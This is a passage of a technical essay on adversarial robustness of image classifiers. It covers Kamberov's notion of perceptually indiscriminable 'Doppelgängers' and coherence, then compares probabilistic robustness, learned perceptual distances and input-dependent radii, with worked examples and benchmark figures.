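Any other input in d(x) is a *Doppelgänger* of x. If the classifier F gives x and one of its Doppelgängers different labels, both are *adversarial Doppelgängers*. A coherent classifier has none:

F(x) = F(y) whenever x ≈ y

Kamberov shows two pictures of a cat that most people cannot tell apart. MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, labels one "tabby" and the other "Persian". He contrasts them with a picture of a dog whose label an attack changed from "Labrador" to "Weimaraner". The attack left visible traces, so the altered picture is an adversarial example but not a Doppelgänger. He thinks the same is true of the great majority of known adversarial examples.

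Vision scientists have long studied *metamers*, stimuli that differ physically but look the same. For example, two lamps can emit different mixtures of wavelengths and still match in colour. Kamberov counts visual metamers as Doppelgängers, along with pairs of images that differ only where people pay no attention. The standard theory of colour matching assumes that matching is transitive, so if lamp A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Under this assumption, stimuli fall into separate groups whose members all match, and a classifier is coherent if it gives every member of a group the same label.

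According to the supplementary material to *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, two inputs are metamers for a neural network if they produce the same activations in one of its layers. All later layers then respond identically to both inputs. This relation is transitive, but human indiscriminability in many settings is not, so a network's metamers cannot in general be the same as a person's.

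### Chains of indiscriminable steps

Because indistinguishability is not transitive, a series of unnoticeable steps can lead from one input to a very different one. Suppose x₁ ≈ x₂ ≈ … ≈ xₙ, and a classifier gives x₁ and xₙ different labels. As with steps smaller than ε, the label must change somewhere along the series, and the inputs just before and after the change are adversarial Doppelgängers. If such chains connect every pair of inputs, then every classifier that uses two or more labels is incoherent somewhere.

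This is the ancient paradox of the heap, or sorites. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, show that the paradox requires few assumptions. They assume that a system always responds in the same way to the same stimulus, as a fixed classifier does. The system is *tolerant* if every stimulus has some set of close stimuli around it that all get the same response. Two stimuli are *connected* if overlapping sets of close stimuli always lead from one to the other. They prove that a tolerant system cannot respond differently to two connected stimuli. The proof requires no numerical distance, since "close" may mean only that two piles differ by one grain.

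The same obstacle arises for other definitions of similarity. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves the same result for a fixed distance ε, provided that a continuous path of realistic images joins any two realistic images. He notes that it also holds for any other similarity relation under which a chain of similar inputs connects any two inputs.

### How many labels a coherent classifier can have

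We can group inputs by putting two in the same group whenever a chain joins them. A coherent classifier must give every input in a group the same label. It can assign any label to each group, because people can tell apart any two inputs from different groups.

If there are p groups, a coherent classifier can therefore use at most p labels. For any smaller number m, Kamberov counts the possible coherent classifiers with S(p, m), the Stirling number of the second kind, which is the number of ways to sort p objects into m non-empty piles. With four groups and two labels, there are seven. If the four groups contain 1,000 images in total, there are 2⁹⁹⁹ − 1 ways to divide the images into two classes, a 301-digit number, and only seven of them are coherent.

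When a task has more labels than there are groups, Kamberov calls it "not well defined", and no training method can make a classifier coherent on it. He also gives a test that counts features instead of groups. It assumes a finite list of features such that two inputs share a feature exactly when people cannot tell them apart. In a coherent classifier, each label must have at least one feature of its own, because two inputs that shared a feature but had different labels would be adversarial Doppelgängers. So the classifier cannot have more labels than there are features. Kamberov leaves open whether human perception uses such features.

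A coherent class can still have typical and marginal members. Kamberov measures an input's affinity with a class by adding up its similarity to every member, weighted by how often each occurs. Inputs with the highest affinity are prototypes, and those with the lowest form the fringe. Even a fringe member has its whole neighbourhood inside the class, so Kamberov describes coherent classes as having no borders. He attributes the decision boundaries that other researchers study to the distances they chose.

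### A worked case with Weber's law

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice in a stimulus is a fixed proportion of the stimulus's intensity. For example, if lights range in brightness from 1 to 10 and the proportion is 0.1, two lights are indiscriminable when the brighter is less than 1.1 times as bright as the dimmer. d(x) therefore runs from x/1.1 to 1.1x, limited to the range 1 to 10.

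Getting from 1 to 10 takes twenty-five steps, each about 9.65% brighter than the last, because twenty-four steps of 10% reach only about 9.85. The whole scale is therefore one group, and no classifier with two labels can be coherent on it. *Golyadkin's torment* (Kamberov, 2024) cites similar evidence for hearing. In experiments from 1875, each pure tone in an octave had a range of frequencies around it that listeners could not distinguish from it, and the width of that range depended on the tone.

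Suppose a classifier labels lights below 5 "dim" and the rest "bright". It labels a light of 4.6 dim and a light of 5.05 bright, but people cannot tell them apart. Every light between 5/1.1 (about 4.55) and 5 × 1.1 (5.5) has the same problem. Kamberov calls this range the *region of conceptual ambiguity*, the set of all inputs that have an adversarial Doppelgänger. If all brightnesses are equally common, it contains 0.955/9, or 10.6%, of the lights.

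He measures how mixed the labels around an input are with *conceptual entropy*. Let pⱼ be the share of d(x) to which the classifier gives label j. The entropy at x is

H(x) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

It is zero if one label covers essentially the whole neighbourhood, and with two labels it is highest when each covers half. With logarithms to base 2, the maximum is one bit. For the threshold at 5:

| Brightness x | Neighbourhood d(x) | Share of d(x) labelled "dim" | Entropy in bits |
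|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.64 to 4.40 | 100% | 0 |
| 4.6 | 4.18 to 5.06 | 93% | 0.36 |
| 4.98 | 4.53 to 5.48 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 5.4 | 4.91 to 5.94 | 9% | 0.43 |
| 6.0 | 5.45 to 6.60 | 0% | 0 |

The supplementary material to *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* analyzes a similar threshold and gives the maximum as 1/2, but by the definition it is log 2, or one bit.

Entropy matters most when an attacker chooses a Doppelgänger at random. A light of 4.6 then changes label only about 7% of the time. An attacker who can choose freely needs only one Doppelgänger with a different label. Kamberov defines an attack's fooling rate as the share of inputs whose label it changes. This rate cannot exceed the share of inputs in the ambiguous region. Here the best attack has a fooling rate of 10.6%, and no Doppelgänger attack can change the label of the other 89.4% of inputs.

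A visible break in the scale makes coherence possible. Suppose that lights with a brightness of up to 5 are red and brighter ones are green. People can tell a light of 4.9 from one of 5.1, so the only coherent way to split the lights into two classes is to separate red from green. A threshold at 6 would give different labels to green lights that look the same. The supplementary material to *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* proves that any scale with one such break has exactly one coherent split into two classes.

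Without the break, incoherence may not be a fault. Suppose a safety rule defines a light as bright if a meter reads 5 or more. A classifier that follows the rule perfectly is incoherent on 10.6% of lights. A coherent classifier must give every light the same label, so it is right at most 56% of the time. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov argue that choices of this sort are arbitrary but that this poses no problem for logic. A rational person can accept that there is a cut-off and deny that close stimuli always deserve the same answer. Coherence is a reasonable demand only if the true labels depend on what people can tell apart.

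### Accuracy and adversarial Doppelgängers

To relate coherence to accuracy, Kamberov assumes that the true labels are coherent and that every neighbourhood has at least some minimum probability. A class's *recall* is the share of its members that the classifier labels correctly. Let k be the largest ratio, over all inputs, of the probability of an input's true class to the probability of its neighbourhood. If there are two classes, each with probability 0.5, and every neighbourhood has probability 0.1, then k is 5.

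His Observation 3 is that a classifier so inaccurate that its recall is below 1/k in every class has an adversarial Doppelgänger for every input it classifies correctly. In the example, 1/k is 0.2, so the correctly labelled part of a class has a probability below 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. That is too small to contain a whole neighbourhood, so some of the neighbourhood must have another label.

Observation 4 applies the same reasoning to errors. If recall is above 1 − 1/k in every class, every misclassified input is an adversarial Doppelgänger. In the example, this happens when recall is above 80%. The mislabelled part of each class then has a probability below 0.1, which is too small to contain a whole neighbourhood, so every error has a correctly labelled Doppelgänger, an input that people cannot tell apart from it. Kamberov calls such a classifier *hypersensitive*, and the only way to make it coherent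 is to remove its errors.

He concludes that accuracy and coherence can conflict only at middling accuracy, or where neighbourhoods have negligible probability. Observation 3 adds little to this in practice, because a classifier with recall below 20% in both classes is worse than a coin toss, which would have a recall of 50% in each.

Observation 4 covers useful classifiers, but it does not mean that every gain in accuracy makes a classifier more coherent. Suppose indiscriminability is transitive and a classifier mislabels 0.1% of each group of indiscriminable images. Its accuracy is 99.9%, but every image has a Doppelgänger with a different label, so an attacker can reach a fooling rate of 100%. Cutting the errors to 0.01% of each group would not change the fooling rate. Kamberov acknowledges that highly accurate classifiers can be this vulnerable.

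The supplementary material to *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* contains a case where coherence first falls and then rises as accuracy improves. Inputs are numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/2, and the true label depends on whether the number is negative. Weber's law holds separately for positive and negative numbers, and people can always tell the two apart. The classifier puts its threshold too high, at some positive number, and adversarial training moves it towards zero. With a Weber constant of 0.1, the figures are:

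| Classifier's threshold | Accuracy | Inputs with an adversarial Doppelgänger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.7 | 66.1% | 4.6% |
| 0.1 | 94.4% | 1.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.7 improves accuracy but makes more inputs ambiguous. Below about 0.7, both improve together.

At a threshold of 0.1, about 91% of the classifier's errors, the numbers between 0 and 0.091, are not adversarial Doppelgängers, because everything indiscriminable from them gets the same wrong label. Observation 4 does not apply, because neighbourhoods shrink to nothing near zero and so have no minimum probability. This shrinking also makes a coherent boundary at zero possible, since no finite number of 10% steps leads from a positive number to a negative one. Weber's law breaks down for real stimuli near zero, where people would probably confuse very weak stimuli with none.

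### What this implies for photographs

Kamberov does not measure the neighbourhoods of real images, but we can calculate how large they would have to be for Observation 4 to apply to a particular network. The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues has 93.68% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so its recall is at most 93.68% in at least one class. Observation 4 would apply to this network only if every image's neighbourhood contained more than 6.3% of the image's class. If indiscriminability were transitive, people could then distinguish at most 15 kinds of cat picture.

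Real neighbourhoods must be far smaller. The average probability of a neighbourhood is the chance that two randomly drawn images are indiscriminable. CIFAR-10's 60,000 images form about 1.8 billion pairs, so even an average of one in a million would mean about 1,800 pairs that nobody can tell apart. With two equal classes and neighbourhoods of one in a million, k is 500,000, and recall must exceed 99.9998% to guarantee that every error is a Doppelgänger. The required recall depends on the smallest neighbourhood, not the average, so a single very unusual photograph can push it even closer to 100%. Observation 4 therefore does not rule out a conflict between accuracy and coherence for current image classifiers.

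If people cannot see a change of one brightness level in one colour of one pixel, a chain of such changes connects any two possible image files of the same size. For CIFAR-10 images, the chain takes at most 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 steps. A coherent classifier would have to give all these files the same label, so no classifier that tells cats from dogs can be coherent on every possible file.

Considering only images that a camera could take probably doesn't help. A camera could photograph a cat as fog slowly thickens until the picture is uniformly grey, then photograph a dog as the fog clears. With enough frames, no two consecutive pictures look different. A third label such as "can't tell" doesn't remove the problem, because the label still changes between consecutive pictures, first from "cat" to "can't tell" and then from "can't tell" to "dog".

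In practice, the importance of ambiguous inputs depends on how often they occur. Few photographs show an animal just disappearing into fog, and a classifier whose only ambiguous inputs were of this kind would be coherent on almost all the inputs that matter. Robust accuracy likewise does not count boundaries that pass through images no camera takes.

The theorems about concentration also apply to coherence wherever a neighbourhood contains a norm ball. Nearly all possible images look like static, and people would be unlikely to notice Dai and Gifford's ℓ2 change of about 6.0 in such an image. So if every possible image counts equally, most images in any class that their theorem covers probably have adversarial Doppelgängers. The theorem does not establish how many photographs have them.

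### Coherence compared with norm-ball robustness

Neither coherence nor norm-ball robustness implies the other. The table compares what each requires when someone alters an image.

| Change to the image | Norm-ball robustness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise inside the ball, too faint to see | Same label | Same label |
| Visible noise inside the ball | Same label | No demand |
| A redrawn stroke inside the ball that turns a 3 into a 5 | Same label | No demand |
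| A change outside the ball that nobody notices | No demand | Same label |
| A visible but harmless change outside the ball, such as a large rotation | No demand | No demand |

On the scale of lights, a single radius can be both too large and too small. A norm ball of radius 0.3 requires the same label for lights of 1 and 1.25, which people easily tell apart, but not for lights of 9 and 9.8, which they cannot. If a classifier's threshold is at 2, the norm ball is the stricter test, since 6.7% of lights lie within 0.3 of the threshold and only 4.2% are ambiguous. At a threshold of 5, coherence is stricter, since 6.7% of lights still lie within 0.3 of the threshold but 10.6% are ambiguous.

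People may also be unable to tell two images apart even when their pixel values are far apart. Two independent samples of fine static at 224 × 224 pixels typically differ by an ℓ2 distance of about 159, more than 300 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. Someone who saw them one after the other would probably not notice the difference. A coherent classifier has to give both the same label, but no commonly used norm ball around one sample would contain the other.

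Coherence never forces a classifier to make an invariance error, as too large a norm ball does. A person who cannot tell two images apart has no basis for labelling them differently. If the true labels are whatever people would say, the two images have the same true label, and a classifier that labels them differently must be wrong about at least one.

Coherence gives no protection against changes that people can see. A sticker on a stop sign can make a classifier label it as a speed limit sign, and the classifier may still be coherent, since people can tell the sign with the sticker from the one without it. Coherence also doesn't require a classifier to correctly label a 3 whose contrast has visibly dropped. Like norm-ball robustness, coherence must be combined with accuracy, since a classifier that gives every input the same label is coherent.

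Kamberov also shows that coherence can be written in terms of a distance. If the shortest chain between two inputs has n steps, their *perceptual distance* is n/(n + 1). If no chain joins them, the distance is 1. Doppelgängers are always 1/2 apart, the smallest distance possible between different inputs, and the lights of brightness 1 and 10 are 25/26 apart. Coherence is then robustness within a distance of 1/2. This has the same form as norm-ball robustness, but the distance is based on people's judgements instead of pixel arithmetic.

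Coherence is easier to specify than a perfectly aligned distance, because we can know which images people cannot tell apart without knowing what any of them shows. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

The supplementary material to *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* argues further that current certificates cannot prevent serious vulnerability to Doppelgängers, because a certified ball may overlap with only a tiny part of d(x). Its evidence comes from scales that obey Weber's law, not from images. In high dimensions, a tiny overlap is also weaker evidence of vulnerability than it sounds. If d(x) were a ball around x in 3,072 dimensions, a certified ball with a radius 1% shorter would contain almost none of its volume, but the certificate would still rule out any Doppelgänger attack that stayed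 within 99% of the distance from x to the edge of d(x).

### Whose perception, and under what conditions

Williamson's definition refers to a particular person at a particular time, so a classifier can be coherent for one person and not for another. Suppose a second person notices differences in brightness only when they reach 20%. For this person, the threshold at 5 makes every light between 4.17 and 6 ambiguous, and this range covers 20.4% of the scale instead of 10.6%.

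Requiring a classifier to be coherent for everyone would have absurd results. Some people with colour blindness cannot tell certain reds from certain greens, and a classifier that was coherent for them could not use the difference between those colours to read a signal. A more sensible standard would count two inputs as indiscriminable only if nobody with relevant experience can tell them apart. But this requirement is weaker, because if one very observant person could tell two images apart, a classifier would be allowed to label them differently even if nobody else could see the difference.

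Whether people can tell two images apart also depends on viewing conditions. They notice more differences when the images are side by side than when they see them a minute apart, and even more if they can zoom in. Someone who can subtract one file from the other on a computer can tell any two different images apart. Each d(x) then contains only x, and every classifier is trivially coherent. Kamberov considers this case unlikely for people because their time and computing ability are limited, but a tester would have to state which tools are allowed.

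Comparing two inputs with a third can change whether a person can tell them apart. Lights of brightness 5 and 5.3 are indiscriminable, but only the first looks different from a light of 5.6. Anyone who makes both comparisons can work out that the first two lights differ. The conditions must therefore specify which other inputs a person may consult.

Treating two inputs as either distinguishable or indistinguishable is a simplification. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov suggest that people's responses to a stimulus are fundamentally probabilistic, so the stimulus determines only how likely each response is. If the chance of noticing a difference rises gradually with its size, a researcher has to choose a cut-off, such as the difference that people detect correctly 75% of the time. A different cut-off would change every neighbourhood and the size of the ambiguous region.

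A classifier can also avoid the chain argument by reporting how likely each label is. It could lower its probability of "dim" by four percentage points at each of the 25 steps from 1 to 10, so that neighboring lights in the chain would get nearly the same output. But anyone who has to act on the output, for example by switching a lamp on or off, would again need a cut-off.

### Testing and training for coherence

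No benchmark like RobustBench exists for coherence, so there are no standard image pairs, viewing conditions or scores. A tester could search for altered images that a classifier mislabels, then check whether people can tell each one from its original. In a common discrimination test, a person sees both images, then a copy of one of them, and says which one it matches. Someone who cannot tell the images apart will be right about half the time. Reliably distinguishing that from a 60% success rate takes about 150 trials per pair, so 1,000 pairs would need about 150,000.

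As with norm balls, failing to find an adversarial input does not prove that none exists. Ruling out all Doppelgängers would require a certificate that covers all of d(x), and nobody has a mathematical description of d(x) for photographs. An existing certificate could still cover part of d(x). If people cannot see any change of up to 1/255 per channel value, a certificate at that ℓ∞ budget excludes every Doppelgänger within that distance.

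Training has the same difficulty. Adversarial training can create altered images without asking people to label them because it assumes that everything in the ball has the original label. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers asking people for the labels but objects that this would be slow and expensive because current methods need so many examples. The supplementary material to *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* reports that no known training method can find Doppelgängers. Some methods focus on the parts of an image that attract attention, but people often tell images apart before they attend to anything in particular, and it is not known whether these methods help.

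Kamberov warns about systems that label any input unlike their training data as "not available". If the training data contains one image but not its Doppelgängers, such a system may recognise that image and reject another that looks exactly the same. The extra label, meant as a precaution, then creates adversarial Doppelgängers.

### Exempting borderline cases

Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, make a related proposal, though they do not cite Kamberov. They start from Hornischer's point that similarity as people judge it has a different structure from a norm. In their approach, a person marks the examples of each class that are clear enough to need a stable label. Borderline examples still have a label, but it may change when the input changes slightly.

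This removes the conflict in the case of the lights. If lights up to 4.5 are clearly dim and lights from 5.5 upwards are clearly bright, a classifier with a threshold at 5 gives every clear case the same label as all its Doppelgängers. The chain from 1 to 10 still crosses the threshold, but only among the exempt lights between 4.5 and 5.5. This exempt zone must be wide enough, because if lights up to 4.9 counted as clearly dim, people could not tell some of them apart from lights that the classifier calls bright.

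Pichler and Tagliaferri express the idea in a formal logic, in which a label is robust at an input if it holds throughout some permitted region around that input. With ordinary distances, any region counts, however small, so almost every classifier would pass. A light of 4.999, for example, would be robustly dim because everything within 0.0005 of it is also dim. They therefore build the permitted regions only from examples that a person has marked as clear. In one illustration, a person marks three of five images of an 8 as clear and none of three images of a 7. The label "8" is then robust for the three clear images, and "7" is not robust for any image.

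To extend this beyond the marked images, they suggest training a classifier with two levels of label, such as "8" and "clear 8", so that it learns a stable core inside each class. The chain argument also applies to the edge of the core, because people will be unable to tell some clear 8s from 8s outside it. This does no harm as long as both get the label "8". Only experiments can show whether a trained network would keep its core far enough from the other digits, and Pichler and Tagliaferri report none.

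## Other weaker requirements and what they give up against an attacker

Nobody can yet train or test an image classifier for coherence, because nobody can compute which photographs a person would confuse. Other proposals are closer to the norm-ball requirement, so researchers can adapt existing attacks and training methods to them. Probabilistic robustness allows the classifier to fail on a small fraction of the changes in the ball. A learned perceptual distance, computed by a neural network, replaces the pixel norm. Input-dependent radii give each input a ball of its own size. In the table, F(x) is the classifier's label for x and y is the true label.

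| Requirement | What must hold at an input x | What an attacker may still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-ball robustness | F(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | Changes outside the ball |
| Probabilistic robustness | Pr[ F(x + δ) ≠ y ] ≤ ρ for a random δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | Changes outside the ball, and up to a fraction ρ of those inside |
| Learned perceptual distance | F(x′) = y for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε | Changes that the network rates as large |
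| Input-dependent radius | F(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r(x) | Small changes to inputs whose r(x) is small |

### Tolerating a fraction of bad changes

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that adversarial training lowers accuracy so much because it treats every point in the ball alike, including a few that are very hard to get right. They choose a probability distribution over the changes in the ball, usually the uniform one, and a tolerance ρ. A classifier passes at an input if a random change drawn from that distribution leads to a wrong label with probability at most ρ. The requirement applies to every input, but with the uniform distribution and ρ = 0.01 it leaves up to 1% of each ball unprotected.

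This method trains a network by drawing random changes to each training image and minimising the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of them. This average is called the conditional value at risk, and investors use it to measure how bad their worst losses are likely to be. Unlike PGD, the method doesn't search for the worst change.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

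| Training | Clean accuracy | Right on at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Their method gave up about half a point of clean accuracy and did best on random changes, but it was no better than ordinary training against an attack. On MNIST, its accuracy was about the same as adversarial training's on random changes (98.54% versus 98.34%) but far lower under PGD attack (26.03% versus 94.45%). Training with a smaller ρ improved accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy.

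### Why the accuracy cost is so small

Robey and colleagues explain the low cost with two classes whose inputs come from Gaussian distributions with different means, and an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. The best linear classifier that tolerates a fraction ρ of bad changes is the same as the best fully robust linear classifier for a smaller budget, which is approximately

v = ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d

Here d is the number of values in an input, and Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability ρ. It is about 2.3 when ρ is 1% and 4.8 when ρ is one in a million. The √d appears because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost parallel to any given flat boundary, so a random change of size ε usually moves the input only about ε/√d towards the boundary.

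| Tolerated fraction of bad changes | Smaller budget v, CIFAR-10 images | Smaller budget v, 224 × 224 colour images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.2% of ε | 0.6% of ε |
| 1 in a million | 8.6% of ε | 1.2% of ε |
| 1 in a billion | 10.8% of ε | 1.5% of ε |

As the number of dimensions d grows, the gap between the best probabilistically robust accuracy and the best clean accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, whereas with ρ = 0 the gap does not vanish. Robey and colleagues present this as an advantage, which it is for random changes, but the loss of accuracy disappears because the protection against an attacker does too. A linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images that tolerates only one bad change in a million may still have a boundary so close to an image that an attacker can cross it with less than a tenth of the budget. A much smaller tolerance hardly helps, since going from one in 100 to one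 in a billion multiplies the protected distance by only 2.6.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) has a related result for ℓ∞ balls that does not assume a linear classifier. If a classifier has the highest possible probabilistic robust accuracy and passes at some input, its label is constant throughout a smaller ball around that input, with radius

ε · (1 − (2ρ)^(1/d))

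For CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.01 and a budget of eight brightness levels, this radius is about a hundredth of one level, so the ball contains no image file except the original. The label may well be constant over a larger region, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Probabilistic robustness can also need fewer training examples than full robustness. For any tolerance ρ₀ below one half, Robey and colleagues construct a family of classifiers for which ordinary learning and probabilistically robust learning at that tolerance both take a constant number of examples. Full robustness takes a number proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀), which is about 20 when ρ₀ is one in a million. A later theorem by Hanneke and Shaeiri implies that a learner that takes a vote among many classifiers needs only a constant number of examples for full robustness on this family. So only learners that must choose a single classifier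 from the family need the extra examples.

### What PRBench found

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark for probabilistic robustness, covering 229 networks, 13 training methods and seven datasets. It reports that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", usually by more than methods designed for that purpose, and suggests that there may be little practical need for the specialised methods.

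Their percentages cover only the test images that a network labels correctly before any change, whereas Robey and colleagues count all test images. The choice affects which method looks best. The table gives the PRBench results for one architecture on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The fourth column covers all test images and is the product of the second and third.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Pass the 99% test, of correctly labelled images | Pass the 99% test, of all images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per pass through the data |
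|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 0% | 3 |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 0% | 3 |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 0% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 46.34% | 30 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 98.14% | 85.9% | 44.77% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 98.24% | 84.8% | 44.01% | 160 |

Zhang and colleagues introduced KL-PGD, a variant of adversarial training. It searches for the change that moves the network's output probabilities farthest from those for the clean image. AT-PR runs several PGD attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it.

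The adversarially trained networks do best on images they label correctly, but they label fewer images correctly. Over all images, the network trained on plain random noise scores more than three points higher, and it is also among those that need the least compute to train. Dividing by clean accuracy also largely reconciles the two studies. Robey and colleagues' 99% scores, divided this way, become about 98% for adversarial training and 94% for their own method.

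Zhang and colleagues think Robey and colleagues' code may be wrong to include misclassified images, because a stable wrong answer is not robustness. But the published formula compares each prediction with the true label, so a stable wrong answer counts as a failure. A percentage of all images is more useful to someone who wants to know how often a deployed classifier will be right.

Adversarial training has a clearer advantage when the noise is larger than in training. At a radius of 0.12, about 31 brightness levels, the PGD-trained network gave the right label on 94.85% of random changes to images it had labelled correctly, while the noise-trained network did so on 70.48%. Over all images, the rates were roughly 80% and 66%. But the noise-trained network's results carried over better from training images to test images. At the radius used in training, its success rate on random changes fell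 by 4.8 points between the two sets, compared with 11.4 points for the PGD-trained network.

The two studies also report different results for the conditional-value-at-risk method. Robey and colleagues said it needed considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in PRBench it took twice as long as PGD. Its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 0.71% in the original study and 41.79% in PRBench, so the two groups probably trained it with different settings. The higher figure did not reflect real robustness, because accuracy fell to zero under stronger attacks.

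PRBench tries 100 random changes per image, too few to check even a 1% tolerance reliably. If 2% of the changes around an image cause errors, the image still has about a 40% chance of passing the 99% test. Errors that occur once in a million changes would almost never appear in a sample of this size.

### Distances computed by a neural network

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi keep the demand that the label hold for every change in a neighbourhood, but they change how the neighbourhood is measured. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), they use LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two images:

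d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

where φ(x) is a list of the network's internal activations for the image x, scaled so that large layers do not dominate. The ball around x contains every image that produces similar activations. It covers every input, and it can include changes that are large in pixel terms, such as a slight shift of the whole picture, provided the network responds to them only weakly.

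They developed attacks that search within this ball and a form of adversarial training that uses those attacks. They claim that the ball closely approximates the set of changes that fool a classifier but people cannot see, and that the training also protects against types of attack it did not include. If so, a defender would not have to guess which pixel norm an attacker will choose.

A perfect version of this distance would come close to a practical test of coherence. But a network's responses are only a stand-in for human perception, and in the 2019 comparison of distances with people's judgements, distances between internal representations also failed to predict when people notice a change. If the distance is too large for an invisible change, that change falls outside the ball and the classifier has no protection against it. An important change can also be given too small a distance,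 and training then makes the classifier ignore something that matters, which is an invariance error.

An attacker can look for such mistakes. As a crude example, suppose the distance compares only the average brightness of each 2 × 2 block of pixels. Adding 100 levels to two pixels of each block and subtracting 100 from the other two, in a checkerboard pattern, leaves every average the same, so the distance is zero even though the pattern is easy to see. LPIPS responds to much more than block averages, but it is still a fixed function with its own adversarial examples. The work on excessive invariance implies that a distance based only on a network's activations could even be zero for two pictures of different things.

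Such a distance is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses and for training than for guarantees. A proof that the label is constant throughout an LPIPS ball would be mathematically valid, but its meaning for a person looking at the image would depend on the accuracy of a network without proven guarantees.

### A different radius for each input

Since no single radius suits every input, some researchers let the radius vary. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) describes two inputs from different classes that lie close together and a third that is far from any other class. Suppose they lie on a line, with a cat at 0, a dog at 1 and another cat at 11. The widest margins come from boundaries at 0.5 and 6, which give the first cat and the dog a radius of 0.5 and the second cat a radius of 5. A fixed radius of 2 would be impossible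 for the first two points, while a fixed radius of 0.5 would be a tenth of what is available at 11.

Chowdhury and Urner turn this idea into a definition in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021). They compare a classifier h with an ideal reference classifier h\*, which has the highest possible accuracy on the data and, roughly, puts its boundaries as far from the data as it can. Let B^h(x) be the largest ball around x in which h gives a constant label. Their adaptive robust loss is 1 if

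h(x) ≠ y, or B^h\*(x) is not contained in B^h(x)

and 0 otherwise. So h must be right at x and must keep its label at least as far out as the ideal classifier does. The requirement covers every input, but the ball shrinks where classes lie close together and grows where they lie far apart. At the ideal classifier itself, the second condition never fails, so its robust error equals its ordinary error. The conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears by definition, at least for that one classifier.

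Nobody knows the ideal classifier for photographs. Chowdhury and Urner acknowledge that their loss cannot be estimated directly from a sample, and they propose a substitute that can be. Any substitute based on distances between collected images may give radii that are too large. For example, Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes. Half that distance is 27 brightness levels, and slightly smaller changes can make people see something else.

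*Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) instead uses the classifier to set a separate radius for each training image. It finds the largest ball, up to a fixed maximum, in which a certifier can prove that the network is right. The certifier passes a range of values for every pixel through the network, layer by layer, to bound the possible outputs. The guarantee weakens steadily as the ball grows, so a simple numerical search can find the radius at which the proof first fails. The aim is to avoid the low clean accuracy caused by requiring the same certified radius for every image.

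The result is a proven radius for each image, which may be zero for some images. These input-dependent radii show where the classifier is weak, but an attacker who can choose the starting image will choose one with a small radius. An average radius, or a score that gives partial credit for small radii, therefore describes the risk only if the attacker cannot choose the starting image.

### Random noise compared with deliberate search

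The gap between random and attacker-chosen changes is largest for probabilistic robustness. Suppose one change in a million causes an error. A tester would need nearly 700,000 random changes for an even chance of finding an error, while an attacker who knows the network's weights can often find one in a few dozen steps of PGD.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured this difference in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained a separate network to tell apart each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. The median test accuracy was 95.80%, and a gradient-based attack worked on 89.96% of test images. For each of those images, they recorded the ℓ2 size of the smallest successful attack they found, then tried 2,000 random changes drawn from balls with radii two, five and ten times that size.

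| Radius of the random changes, compared with the smallest attack | Vulnerable test images with at least one error in 2,000 tries |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

For more than 97% of the vulnerable images, none of the 2,000 random changes caused an error, even at five times the size of the attack. Some of these changes were so large that a person could hardly recognise the aeroplane in the picture, while the attacked images looked almost untouched. The contrast was even greater for ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier. The attack caused an error on 94.2% of images, but random changes ten times as large did so on only 2.5% of those.

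Sutton and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem about a flat decision boundary at a distance ε from an image. If a random change comes from a ball of radius r around the image, it crosses the boundary with a probability of at most

½ · (1 − ε²/r²)^(d/2)

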